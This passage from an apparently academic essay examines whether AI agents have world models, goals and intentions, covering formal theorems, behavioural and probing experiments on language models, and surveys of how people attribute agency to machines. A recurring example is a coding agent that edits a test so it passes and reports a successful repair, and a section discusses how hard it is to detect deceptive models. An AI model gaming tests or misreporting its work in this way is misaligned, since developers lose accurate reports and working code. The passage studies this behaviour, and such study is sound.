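The best policy is to take the umbrella when the overall chance of rain, m + (1 − m)r, is above 0.5. As the researcher gradually raises m, the agent starts taking the umbrella at m = 0.375. Solving 0.375 + 0.625r = 0.5 gives r = 0.2, so the agent behaves as though the natural chance of rain is 20%, although it has never stated a probability. The researcher can find out what the agent treats as a cause of rain in the same way. If the agent takes the umbrella at a lower m after learning that she has reduced the air pressure, its policy implies that low pressure causes rain.

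Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all had the same treatment. She has to judge who is most at risk without first experimenting on anyone. To do this well on many such wards, she must know how treatments affect diseases and how diseases cause symptoms. A medical AI system that performed equally well would need similar knowledge.

### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

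A coding agent's edits change the files it works on, so the first assumption excludes it, though Richens and Everitt expect that the result could extend to such cases. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related theorem for agents whose actions do change their environment. They consider an agent that accepts a variety of goals, each of which may be a sequence of up to n subgoals. Whatever the goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its policy then determines an estimate of P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state, with an error of at most:

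√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The heater in the earlier decision process warms a cold room with probability 0.8. If an agent can handle sequences of 101 subgoals with δ = 0.2, its policy determines this probability to within about 0.063. With sequences of 401 subgoals, the error is at most about 0.032. An agent that often fails at long tasks can therefore still contain an accurate model.

The method gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose the agent will try to heat a cold room ten times, but must first press one of two buttons. If it presses red, it succeeds when at most k of the attempts work. If it presses green, it succeeds when more than k work. With k = 7, green has a 68% chance of success, so a good agent presses green. With k = 8, red has a 62% chance, so it presses red. The switch between 7 and 8 suggests that the heater works about eight times in ten.

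Richens and colleagues assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that the probabilities of moving between them don't change over time, and that the agent can see which state it is in, can get from any state to any other, and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that sometimes act at random and can't see the full state of the environment. For agents that act at random, the proof requires δ to be less than one half, and the estimates are less accurate. Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals than the original theorem assumed.

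The theorem doesn't apply to agents that are good only at bringing about immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover a useful model from such an agent's policy, even if the policy is perfect. For a thermostat, for example, "heat if cold" is the best rule for warming the room on the next step whether the heater works 80% of the time or 30%, so nobody can tell from the rule how reliable the heater is.

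### Do these agents have beliefs?

These theorems make it harder to dismiss a very capable agent as a bundle of reflexes. Its policy must contain information about what different actions would lead to, and the longer the tasks it can succeed at, the more accurate that information must be. Like a belief, this information can serve many different desires. The umbrella agent has something like a belief about rain, at least in how it chooses.

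But something can contain information without believing it, as a tree's rings contain information about past summers although the tree has no beliefs about them. The theorems show that an outsider could reconstruct a model by questioning the agent, and they require no assumptions about how the agent works inside. A lookup table like Block's, which lists the best action for every goal and history, would also meet the conditions, although it never uses a model to make predictions.

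A functionalist would want to know whether the agent's internal states function as beliefs. Richens and Everitt discuss better evidence of this from an experiment by Li and colleagues (2022), who trained a language model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal representation of the board. When the researchers altered that representation, the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board, even for positions unlike those in its training. The representation is closer to a belief than anything the theorems alone can establish, because it affects what the model does next.

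The theorems don't address desires. In the 2024 theorem the researcher already knows the agent's utility, and in the 2025 theorem the goal is an input. An agent that pursues whatever goal it receives might have none of its own. Richens and colleagues also note that their method complements an older one, which infers an agent's goal from its policy and a model of the world. Each method needs what the other produces, so an observer who knows neither the goal nor the model can't use either. Guessing the goal is unreliable because any behaviour fits some goal.

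The theorems don't require an agent to have intentions either. To complete a long sequence of subgoals, an agent has to take account of its progress, but it could do this by looking at the history and working out the best next action from scratch each time. It doesn't have to settle on a plan, resist reconsidering it or rule out options that conflict with it. So an agent could have an excellent model of the world, and perhaps beliefs, without having agency in the standard sense.

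### Agents inside the world they reason about

In all of these theorems, the agent is separate from its environment. It receives states, sends back actions, and affects the world in no other way. According to Flint, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski point out in their work on embedded agency that real agents, by contrast, are made of the same basic building blocks as everything around them. A robot's computer warms the room as it calculates, and a falling brick can break the computer.

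An agent that reasons about a world it is part of must also reason about itself, which creates problems. It can't store a complete description of a world that includes its own memory, because the description would have to contain itself along with everything else. If it can alter its own program, it also has to predict how a changed version of itself would think, but in the usual picture an agent's thinking can change only through its official actions.

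Garrabrant and Demski also discuss a problem that arises when an agent imagines alternatives. Suppose a program must choose between £5 and £10, and it can prove from its own code that it will take the £10. To compare the options, it has to consider what would happen if it took the £5. But it has proved that it won't, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a false statement, so it could validly conclude that taking the £5 would make it a millionaire. People don't usually have this trouble, partly because they can't read their own code, but a theory of rational choice ought to explain how to avoid it.

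A coding agent is embedded in a more practical way. Its notes, its instructions and the software that runs its loop may all be files on the same computer as the program it is repairing. If it edits its instructions, it changes both part of its environment and how it will behave from then on. Sutton and Barto's rule that an agent ends where its absolute control ends doesn't clearly determine whether the notes belong to the agent or to its environment, because the agent may control them completely while also depending on them.

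Flint stops looking for the boundary and studies the whole system. This avoids some of the confusion, but it gives up too much for anyone who wants to know whether the coding agent itself is pursuing a goal, as opposed to the agent, the developer and the computer together. The review of his essay makes the related objection that the difficulty of embedded agency is to define learning without separating the learner from the world, and that Flint's definition doesn't mention learning.

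### Four choices behind every verdict

If the world doesn't supply a boundary, whoever studies an agent has to draw one. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this is one of several prior choices behind any judgement about agency, and they call these choices together a reference frame. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A system has agency only if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal.
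2. Whether it meets each condition depends on a choice that is arbitrary.
3. Therefore, whether it has agency depends on those choices.

They adapt the conditions from the three biological ones. For the boundary, they use Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which may be part of the person or part of the surroundings depending on how the person is using it. Similarly, a boundary around a reinforcement learner might include its whole neural network or only the last few layers, and the choice can change which policy is best.

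Abel and colleagues argue that any causal test for the source of an action depends on which variables a researcher includes. Their example contrasts a bird flapping its wings, which seems to be the source of its movement, with a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball, which does not. Kenton and colleagues say that their own procedure also depends on the choice of variables. If a researcher leaves the cheese out of her model of a mouse, the procedure will label the mouse's position as what the mouse wants. If she leaves out the mouse's choice, it will label the position as the decision.

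On goals, Abel and colleagues point out that any behaviour fits some goal, so someone has to supply a principle, such as Dennett's test of usefulness, for separating meaningful goals from trivial ones.

Whether a system is adaptive depends on which changes count. If any change in output counts, a working thermostat adapts whenever it switches the heating on, but if the rule that produces the output has to change, it never adapts. The dispute over whether a coding agent changes its policy when it reads a new message also depends on which changes count.

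The table below applies the four choices to the coding agent.

| Choice | A frame that favours agency | A frame that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | The model, its loop and its notes | The model's fixed settings alone |
| Source of action | The agent's choice of command is one of the variables | The variables trace each command back to training and the developer's request |
| Goal | A goal counts if it helps to predict the next edit | A goal counts only if failure threatens the system's survival |
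| Adaptivity | Trying a new approach after a failed test is enough | Only a lasting change to the model is enough |

### Does this make agency arbitrary?

Abel and colleagues present their argument as purely philosophical. They acknowledge that they don't define a reference frame mathematically or give a formal proof, and the argument has at least two gaps.

One gap in the argument is that whether a system meets all the conditions might not depend on the frame, even if each separate condition does. A system could meet each condition in some frame but never meet all of them in the same frame. Another system could meet them all in every frame that anyone has a reason to use. The claims about the separate conditions also cover only "nearly all" systems, "many" systems or the existence of some cases, so they don't show that every verdict can change.

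The argument also relies on weakened versions of the biological conditions. Barandiaran and his colleagues required an agent to create its own boundary, not just to have one that an observer could draw. A bacterium makes its own membrane, while a person doesn't grow the stick, and both facts hold wherever an observer draws the boundary. Likewise, a rock's behavior may fit the goal of rolling downhill, but the rock doesn't die if it fails. Deciding that self-production matters to agency is still a choice of definition, but almost every concept requires one.

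Even when agency depends on a frame, it need not be arbitrary. The term "frame" comes from physics, where a passenger on a train is at rest relative to her seat and moving at 100 miles per hour relative to the station. Both statements are objectively true. Similarly, once a researcher has chosen her variables, whether the mouse changes its rule is a matter of fact, and she could be wrong about it.

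But physicists also have exact rules for converting a speed in one frame into a speed in another, and nobody has supplied such rules for agency. The closest thing would be a proof that some verdicts about agency stay the same when the frame changes. In one example from Kenton and colleagues, a reinforcement learner has an actor that picks actions and a critic that predicts how much reward each will bring. Their procedure finds two agents if the model describes both parts in detail, but only one if it leaves the details out. It finds at least one agent either way. Kenton expected this to hold in general when a researcher simplifies a model by merging variables, but had no proof.

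Without such a result, people can still choose frames for good reasons. A developer who wants to predict whether a coding agent will alter another test should include its notes and its loop in the frame, because both affect what it does next. Someone deciding how to train the next model should include the training process, because that is what she can change. The two may locate the agency in different places without contradicting each other. The choice of frame would be arbitrary only if nothing depended on it, or if someone chose it to get the verdict they wanted.

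## Tests of goals and intentions in language-model agents

Before running experiments, a researcher has to decide where the agent ends and which changes matter. Since 2024, several groups have tested language models for goals and intentions. Most of them give a model a goal and measure how the model pursues it. Researchers can learn more easily from such tests whether the goal affects the model's behaviour than whether the model is committed to anything.

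### Effort and ability

A coding agent that leaves a fault unrepaired may lack the skill, or it may have the skill and not use it. The predictive score that MacDermott and colleagues proposed can be low in both cases. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use the resources and capabilities it has to achieve a given goal, and score it as follows:

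GD = (R_actual − R_random) / (R_able − R_random)

R_actual is the model's average result, and R_random is the average result of acting at random. R_able is the result the model would get if it fully used the abilities it shows on smaller tasks. A score of 1 means full use of those abilities, and 0 means the model did no better than chance.

In one task, the model has to choose two simulated blocks and build the tallest possible tower from them. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and each measurement has a random error of about 10%. The model is told that repeated measurements give a better estimate. In a separate task, the model only has to estimate the height of one block. Everitt and colleagues add the errors from that task to the true heights of the blocks in the tower task to work out which two the model would have picked if it had measured equally well in both tasks.

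Suppose there are three blocks, of 10, 8 and 6 cm. Towers of two randomly chosen blocks average 16 cm. If a model measures well enough to average 17.8 cm but its towers average 17.2 cm, it gains 1.2 cm over random choice out of a possible 1.8 cm, so it scores about 0.67. A model that measures less accurately and could average only 17.2 cm scores 1 if it reaches that height.

The other main tasks involve splitting the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In the hardest version, the model must measure the blocks, choose an arrangement and build it, while the software replaces 20% of its actions with random ones and adds stray text from Wikipedia to some of its messages.

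Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Much more capable models have since replaced all eight. Most of the tested models did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, though they seemed to fall slightly short on tasks that involved measuring. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built poor towers anyway.

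The score also differed from task success. GPT-4o built specified towers almost perfectly, but it did no better than the other models when it also had to choose the arrangement, so its score was low. The models kept roughly the same ranking across the tasks. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, but encouragement did not close the gap.

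A low score need not mean that a model has no goal, because Everitt and colleagues measure only its pursuit of the goal in the prompt. Developers often train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, so a model may be giving up some precision for speed. Similarly, a man who measures a shelf only once because it is late still intends to put it up. A high score would not establish an intention either. The thermostat in the earlier decision process would score 1 because no policy available to it would do better.

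### Looking for a map, a goal and a plan

An agent that walks into a wall may have no goal, or it may have one but be wrong about where the walls are. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore examined a model's internal representations as well as its moves. They used GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model released in 2025 that was far behind the leading models by late 2026. The model received each maze in full as text and had to reach a goal square one step at a time. The mazes ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares.

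The model made more mistakes in mazes that were larger or had more walls. Rotating or mirroring a maze, which leaves it equally hard, made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. But when Arghal and colleagues removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. They suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

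The researchers trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict the contents of each square from the numbers inside the model as it processes text. Their best probe classified about 70% of squares correctly. It placed the goal and the agent less than two squares from their true positions on average, even in the largest mazes, but it was worse at finding walls. A simpler probe, which could only add up weighted inputs, reached 39% in a setting where the better one reached 76%. The model therefore seems to contain a rough map of the maze, in a form that is hard to read.

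The rough map might explain some of the mistakes. Among moves that were wrong in the real maze, an average of 58% would have been right if the decoded map were accurate. Some of these matches must be coincidence, since there are only four possible moves and more than one may be right. Overall, about 87% of moves fitted the real maze and about 83% fitted the decoded map, so the map captures at best only part of the information the model used.

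Evidence of a plan was weaker. Arghal and colleagues trained another probe to predict the model's next ten moves at once. The probe got the next move right 42% of the time before the model wrote out its reasoning and 66% of the time afterward. It got the next five moves all right at most 7% of the time. Random guessing would do so only 0.1% of the time, but that is easy to beat because an agent crossing an open space often repeats the same move. The probe also predicted the longer sequences slightly better before the reasoning than after it, whereas a person usually has a clearer plan after thinking.

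It remains unclear whether the model uses the information the probes found. Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's internal numbers with those it produced for a maze where the goal or the agent was somewhere else. This changed the model's moves only when they altered all the layers at once, and only at certain points in the text. Altering a single layer at the points where the probes had worked did not change the moves. However, when Li and colleagues altered their Othello model's internal representation of the board, its predicted moves changed to match the altered board.

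Even a perfect probe for the goal square would show only where the model represents the square, not that the model is trying to reach it. To find a goal in the fuller sense, researchers would have to show that some internal state causes the model to choose moves toward whichever square is the target.

### Would the agent still act if it didn't need to?

Under the basic definition of intention in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024), an agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if another action would have been just as good for the agent had it been certain to cause the same outcome. Applying this definition doesn't require finding any particular state in the agent.

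In one example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if the insurer were going to pay him anyway. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

To apply the definition to the coding agent, suppose a passing test is worth 10 to the agent and making an edit is worth −1. The agent alters the test, and the change triggers an automatic email to one of the developer's colleagues. The table compares altering the test with leaving the files alone.

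| Situation | Value of altering the test | Value of leaving the files alone |
|---|---|---|
| As things are | 9 | 0 |
| The test will pass anyway | 9 | 10 |
| The test will stop detecting the fault anyway | 9 | 10 |
| The colleague will get an email anyway | 9 | 0 |

The agent intends the test to pass, because it would have no reason to alter the test if the test were going to pass anyway. It also intends the test to stop detecting the fault, since that is how it makes the test pass. It doesn't intend to send the email, because it would still have a reason to change the files if an email were certain to be sent anyway. The result would be the same if the agent wanted only the developer's approval and needed a passing test to get it.

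Sometimes no single outcome is a sufficient reason to act. In another example from Ward and colleagues, Alice gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to reduce her tax, but none of these reasons alone would persuade her. Under their full definition, the intended outcomes are therefore the smallest set that would together make another action just as good. Alice also receives the charity's newsletter, but she doesn't intend that outcome because it isn't in the set.

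Researchers can't directly observe how much a language model values an outcome, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version. A researcher guarantees the outcome and checks whether the agent changes its policy. For example, she could set up the software to report a pass whatever the files contain, and tell the coding agent this. If the agent then left the test alone, that would be evidence that it had intended to get a pass. If it still altered the test, getting a pass would not have been enough of a reason for doing so. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree if the agent responds optimally to every change and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so.

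Ward and colleagues apply the behavioural version to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023 and has since replaced. When a user said that he might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew an aspirin, GPT-4 told him to call for help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. They take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended him to get medical help. They also told GPT-4 to get a user to say "banana". It dropped hints about yellow fruit, stopping if the user mentioned a banana but continuing if the user mentioned an apple.

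These exchanges are only early evidence, because single demonstrations don't establish how reliably GPT-4 behaved this way. In one that went wrong, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him how to make C-4. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that the name may have made avoiding harm more important to it than being helpful.

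A more general problem, which also affects Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent, is deciding what counts as a change of policy. For these demonstrations, Ward and colleagues assume that a language model has changed its policy if its answer has a different meaning. If a different output were enough, a thermostat would count as intending to warm a room, because it stops heating when something else warms the room. Ward and colleagues accept that the behavioural definition could apply to a very broad range of systems, and consider it most appropriate for those that behave like rational agents.

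The definition also covers only the intention *with which* an agent acts, which Ward and colleagues distinguish from an intention for the future, such as the woman's intention to visit her sister on Saturday. They say their definition includes commitment because an agent chooses a whole policy, which also settles its later decisions. But a thermostat also has a policy that settles what it will do later, although it never decides anything.

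### The Functional Intentionality Test

*Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) proposes a test of how closely a system's behaviour resembles intentional action. An evaluator gives the system planning problems, tasks with software tools, and interruptions, and scores it from 0 to 4 on each of five dimensions, one of which is commitment.

| Dimension | A score of 0 | A score of 4 |
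|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Only reacts | Keeps to its goals across different contexts |
| Foresight | Anticipates nothing | Reliably compares several possible futures |
| Volition | Acts only when prompted | Keeps directing its own activity across contexts |
| Temporal commitment | Abandons tasks immediately | Keeps to its plans despite hostile interference |
| Coherence | Reasons in contradictory ways | Reasons consistently across contexts |

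The overall score is the average of the five scores. A system that scores below 1 is at level 0. Levels 1, 2 and 3 start at scores of 1, 2 and 3, and level 4 starts at 3.6. Chiappetta and Mahari want these levels to guide how closely people supervise a system, and they don't claim that a high level makes it conscious or legally responsible.

They report no scores for any real system. Their one example, a hypothetical assistant that drafts contracts, scores about 3.0, or level 3. They describe the test, which Lassiter and Bent include in their compendium, as an unvalidated proposal, and say researchers still need to find out whether different evaluators would give the same scores.

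Averaging the dimensions can also hide the one that matters most to Bratman's account. A system that scored 4 on every other dimension and 0 on temporal commitment would average 3.2 and reach level 3, even though it abandoned every task immediately. A high commitment score could also be misleading. The sphex wasp keeps to its routine through dozens of interruptions, but only because it can't do anything else. An intention should survive distractions but give way to good reasons for changing course, so a test needs to include both.

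### Why a model's beliefs are hard to establish

To know whether an agent meant to do something, an observer usually has to know what it believed. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that beliefs are harder to determine in language models than in people or animals. Evaluating a method for detecting when a model deliberately misleads someone requires examples in which the model is definitely trying to mislead, and they conclude that researchers don't yet have enough of them.

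Some researchers, like Dennett, attribute a belief to a system if doing so helps to predict what it will do. Someone who knows two out of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions can often infer the third. For example, if a dog runs to the kitchen, an observer can usually assume that it wants food and guess that it believes there is food there. But nobody knows what drives a language model has, if any, so the observer has to guess both its beliefs and its desires from the same behaviour.

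A model's beliefs also seem to change with the prompt. In one experiment, Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini then identified itself as Qwen and was very hard to talk out of it. Telling Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect, so the researchers suspect that the original prompt had changed what Gemini believed, in which case it wasn't lying when it said that it was Qwen.

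In other cases the model seems to treat the prompt as fiction, in which case the lies it writes for a character aren't its own. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a scenario in which a secret service agent has a reason to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini wrote the character's false assurance, but it also described his rigid posture and the adrenaline in his veins. When they told the model to stop role-playing in scenarios from the same collection, it almost always identified itself as Gemini again.

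It is also hard to separate what a chatbot says from what it does. People can detect a lie when someone's actions contradict their words, but if a chatbot contradicts itself, an observer has two statements and no obvious way to tell which one reflects its belief. Smith and colleagues suggest that coding agents might be easier to study, because their actions can conflict with what they write. For example, if a coding agent reports a successful repair after editing only the test, an observer can compare the report with the edit.

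But they doubt that such an agent is carrying out a strategy. They think that models which alter tests are probably showing a learned reflex, like a dog that whines at the door as though it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining at an owner who clearly doesn't believe it, it probably isn't trying to influence what the owner thinks. A researcher could test the coding agent in a similar way, by telling it that the developer compares every test with the original. An agent that altered tests to mislead the developer would then have a reason to stop, while one acting from habit might carry on.

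But if the agent did stop, it might have read the message as an instruction not to edit tests. The same ambiguity affects the test that Ward and colleagues propose. Telling an agent that a test will pass anyway is supposed to change only one fact, but it may also change what the agent takes its task to be. Researchers could reduce this problem by changing the files instead of the instructions and letting the agent discover the change, or by trying many wordings of the message.

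A model's written reasoning is of some help in detecting deception, because current models struggle to carry out complicated deceptions without writing them out. Smith and colleagues consider the case fairly clear when a model writes that it is going to mislead someone and then does so. But the written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced the answer, and a model may have been deceptive even if its reasoning shows no sign of it.

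### Preferences under different prompts

If a model's preferences changed with every rewording, it would be hard to say that it had lasting aims. Studies from 2026 found that wording has a large effect on some choices. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) compared two logically equivalent versions of a choice, with 1,640 responses to each, across several families of models. The models chose option B in 4.3% of responses to one version and 68.8% of responses to the other.

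The effect varies between models. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) compared how often 30 models preferred long-term options in eight scenarios. In some models the proportion changed by more than 20 percentage points, and in others it hardly changed. Small features of a prompt can matter too. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) used 50 ways of asking a model which of two items it preferred, and found that phrasing the prompt as a command seemed to bias answers towards whichever option came first.

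Models also give different advice when the same odds are framed as a chance of gain rather than a chance of loss. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) found this in all seven models it tested. In a further check of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have since replaced, the recommendation fell into a different category in 37% of matched cases. The figure was 34% when more conversational prompts replaced the fixed templates. These results concern the advice that models give to users, which may not reflect any goals of the models' own.

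The best evidence for stable preferences comes from *AI Revealed Preferences*, by Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026). They made 20 models choose between tasks and then do the ones they chose, so their choices had consequences. The models tended, for example, to favour technical jobs over real estate and explaining concepts over giving relationship advice. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. Wang and colleagues also argue that training objectives don't explain many of these preferences, including one for leisure.

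These findings are compatible, because a model could reliably prefer technical work and still give inconsistent answers to questions about odds. Wording also affects people's answers, and we don't usually conclude from this that they have no preferences. But a stable preference is closer to a desire than to an intention.

### Which roles of intention researchers have tested

Researchers have tested two of Bratman's four roles fairly directly, at least for goals that somebody else gave the model. The table also includes experiments in which Liu and colleagues changed or removed a coding agent's plan.

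| Role | Closest tests | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Controls conduct | Effort with blocks (Everitt and colleagues); stopping when the outcome is certain (Ward and colleagues); removing the plan (Liu and colleagues) | Whether the model has committed itself to the goal |
| Resists reconsideration | Rebuilding a fallen tower (Everitt and colleagues); repeating the plan (Liu and colleagues) | Whether the model can tell good reasons to reconsider from bad ones |
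| Prompts reasoning about means | Fetching the key (Arghal and colleagues); adding a step to reproduce the fault (Liu and colleagues) | Whether the model settles on the means or works them out afresh at each step |
| Rules out incompatible options | No direct test | Almost everything |

The strongest evidence for goals and intentions in these models comes from tests of whether they take the steps a goal requires. GPT-OSS-20B always fetched the key when it needed to open the door. But it could see the whole maze before each move, so it may never have needed to adopt a plan.

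Resistance to reconsideration has been only partly tested. Everitt and colleagues asked models to build a tower of 15 blocks and recorded whether they started again after it collapsed partway through. The models that used their abilities most fully also tended to rebuild, though the Gemini models didn't fit the pattern. Rebuilding is a sign of persistence, but the task gave the models no good reason to stop. Everitt and colleagues also warn, about a related measure, that a language model can get stuck repeating itself, which looks like persistence but isn't deliberate.

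The coding agent could be used to test both this role and the one that nobody has tested directly. A researcher could let the agent write a plan to repair the function without touching the tests, then leave a comment in the files explaining how to make the test pass by changing one line. If the plan worked as an intention, the agent would take this shortcut less often than without a plan, and when it did take it, it would usually revise the plan first. In other runs, the researcher could interrupt the agent either with a good reason to change course, such as news that the developer is about to delete the function, or with something irrelevant. She would also need runs in which the same plan appeared as somebody else's notes, to check whether any effect depended on the plan being the agent's own.

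## How ordinary people attribute agency to machines

Most people who say that a machine is trying to do something haven't tested it. Psychologists and experimental philosophers study when people talk this way and what they mean. Their results matter here because "know", "want" and "intend" are everyday words, and a philosopher who defines them too strictly may describe something that ordinary speakers don't mean.

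### Moving shapes

Heider and Simmel (1944) showed undergraduate women a short film in which two triangles and a circle move in and around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. In the first experiment, they asked 34 of the women to write down what happened. All but one described the shapes as living beings, usually people, and the exception wrote almost entirely about geometry.

In a second experiment, the experimenters told participants to interpret the movements as the actions of persons and used a questionnaire to ask what kind of person each shape was. According to UC San Diego's *Heider-Simmel Response Explorer*, 97% described the big triangle as aggressive or a bully, and 75% described the circle as fearful or timid. These often-cited figures come from participants who had been told to see persons, so the first experiment is better evidence that people do so unprompted.

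*Perception in dynamic scenes* (2019) describes observers of the film as "almost inevitably" interpreting the shapes as rational agents with intentions, desires and beliefs. But someone can see a triangle as a bully without believing that triangles have desires, just as a straight stick in water looks bent to people who know it's straight.

### Planning without feeling

Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) asked 2,040 people to compare 13 characters in pairs. The characters included a baby, a frog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Each survey concerned one of 18 mental capacities, such as feeling pain. The researchers then grouped the capacities into dimensions. Memory and planning, for example, belonged to the same dimension if the characters people rated highly for one also rated highly for the other.

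They found two dimensions, which they called experience and agency. Science News' *Two dimensions of mind perception* lists hunger, fear, pain, desire and joy under experience, and self-control, morality, memory, planning, communication and thought under agency. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) report that Kismet ranked between a young chimpanzee and a five-year-old child for agency, but roughly level with a dead person for experience. They note that other researchers have proposed models with one, three or five dimensions.

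The researchers chose the name "agency" for one group of capacities, and they didn't ask participants what an agent is. Agency in their sense differs from agency in the standard philosophical sense because desire belongs to the other dimension, while on Davidson's account nobody acts intentionally without a desire or something like it. A character could therefore rank highly for agency even if people thought it wanted nothing.

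Ladak and colleagues ran a newer survey that included language models. Their 975 American participants each rated 13 entities from a set of 26, which included 14 AI systems. The agency score, from 0 to 100, averaged ratings of an entity's ability to make plans and work toward goals and its ability to exercise self-control. Adult humans scored 94 and rocks 4. The AI systems ranged from 22, for a robot puppy, to 39, for Cicero, a program that plays the strategy game Diplomacy. All of them scored lower than an ant, with at least a medium effect size.

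One of the systems was AgentGPT, a language-model agent. Participants read that it carries out tasks autonomously and achieves complex goals by breaking instructions into subtasks. Even so, its agency score did not differ significantly from a chicken's. ChatGPT's score for experience did not differ significantly from a rock's.

People rated the robot Kismet above a chimpanzee on agency in 2007, but they rated every AI system in the newer survey far below one. People may have become less impressed by machines, but the questions also changed. The 2007 measure included memory and communication, which are easy to attribute to a machine, and the newer measure included neither.

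Participants didn't base moral responsibility on agency alone. Ladak and colleagues also asked how wrong it would be for each entity to harm someone, and how much it would deserve to be held responsible for a bad outcome. Tesla's self-driving car scored highest among the AI systems, at 55, about the same as a chimpanzee. Cicero, which had the highest agency score, scored relatively low. Perhaps participants considered how much damage each system could do, since a car can kill someone more easily than a board-game program can.

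### Lying robots and polluting robots

Kneer (2021), in *Can a Robot Lie?*, tested whether people think a machine did a particular thing on purpose, which ratings of general capacities don't establish. In the study's story, a hotel receptionist called Ken knows that the manager doesn't want to be disturbed, so he tells a guest that the manager isn't in the hotel. Some of the 333 participants read that Ken was an experienced employee, and others that he was an advanced robot.

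When the manager was in her office, 92% of participants said Ken had lied, whether he was a human or a robot. In another version, she had gone out without Ken's knowledge, so his statement was accidentally true. In that version, 75% said the human had lied and 64% said the robot had. The difference was not statistically significant, and the effect was small (φ = 0.13, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one).

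In every version, about three-quarters or more of the participants said that Ken intended to deceive the guest. They said this less often of the robot than of the human when the statement was accidentally true (φ = 0.28), but not when it was false. They blamed the robot and the human about equally.

In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) added a company to the comparison. Their 513 participants read about Jarvis, who used a fertiliser that polluted the groundwater. Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot, and either knew about the pollution or didn't. In some versions many people fell ill, while in others heavy rain prevented any harm.

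Stuart and Kneer measured effects by partial eta squared, the share of the variation in answers that one factor explains after setting aside what the other factors explain. Whether Jarvis knew about the pollution had a large effect on blame (0.219), while the kind of agent had a small one (0.038). The kind of agent had no significant overall effect on how much knowledge or desire participants attributed to Jarvis. Participants generally agreed that he knew about the pollution when the story said so, but their average ratings of whether he wanted to pollute stayed below the midpoint of the scale.

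Oddly, participants who read that the robot knew about the pollution blamed it less when people fell ill than when nobody did. Stuart and Kneer suggest that serious harm may make people look for a human who is really responsible. The difference was only just significant (p = 0.047), and each version of the story had only about 43 readers, so the result needs replication.

A weakness that matters more for this question is that the stories in both experiments attribute mental states to their characters. They state that Ken "knows" and "thinks" things, and half of the Jarvis stories state that he knows about the pollution. Readers will agree that even a teapot knows the way home if the story says it does, so high agreement may partly show that participants understood the story. Participants' agreement that Ken intended to deceive is better evidence because the story doesn't state his intention,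 but they infer it from beliefs that the story has already given him.

People don't accept every such attribution. Kneer mentions a study he and Mikalonytė conducted on paintings by AI systems. Even participants who considered a painting art were unwilling to say that the system wanted to make it, believed it was doing so, or did so intentionally.

### Do people mean it literally?

A driver who says that her car doesn't want to start may not believe that it has desires. If participants talk about robots in the same way, their answers reveal little about whether they think robots have minds.

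Stuart and Kneer tested this by asking participants how far they agreed with four statements shown on one screen: that Jarvis knew the groundwater would be polluted, that he "knew" it (in scare quotes), that he had information about it, and that he was aware of it. They reasoned that people who meant "knew" only as a metaphor would prefer the scare quotes or the more cautious wording for the robot. But the differences between the four ratings did not depend significantly on whether Jarvis was a human, a company or a robot (p = 0.39, partial eta squared 0.004).

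This is only modest evidence for a literal reading, because participants could agree with all four statements and didn't have to give up "knew" to choose "had information". The result for the company is also hard to interpret. Either people think a company literally knows things, in which case their idea of knowledge doesn't require a single conscious mind, or they were speaking loosely about the company and the test failed to detect it. A test that made people choose the most accurate statement would be more informative.

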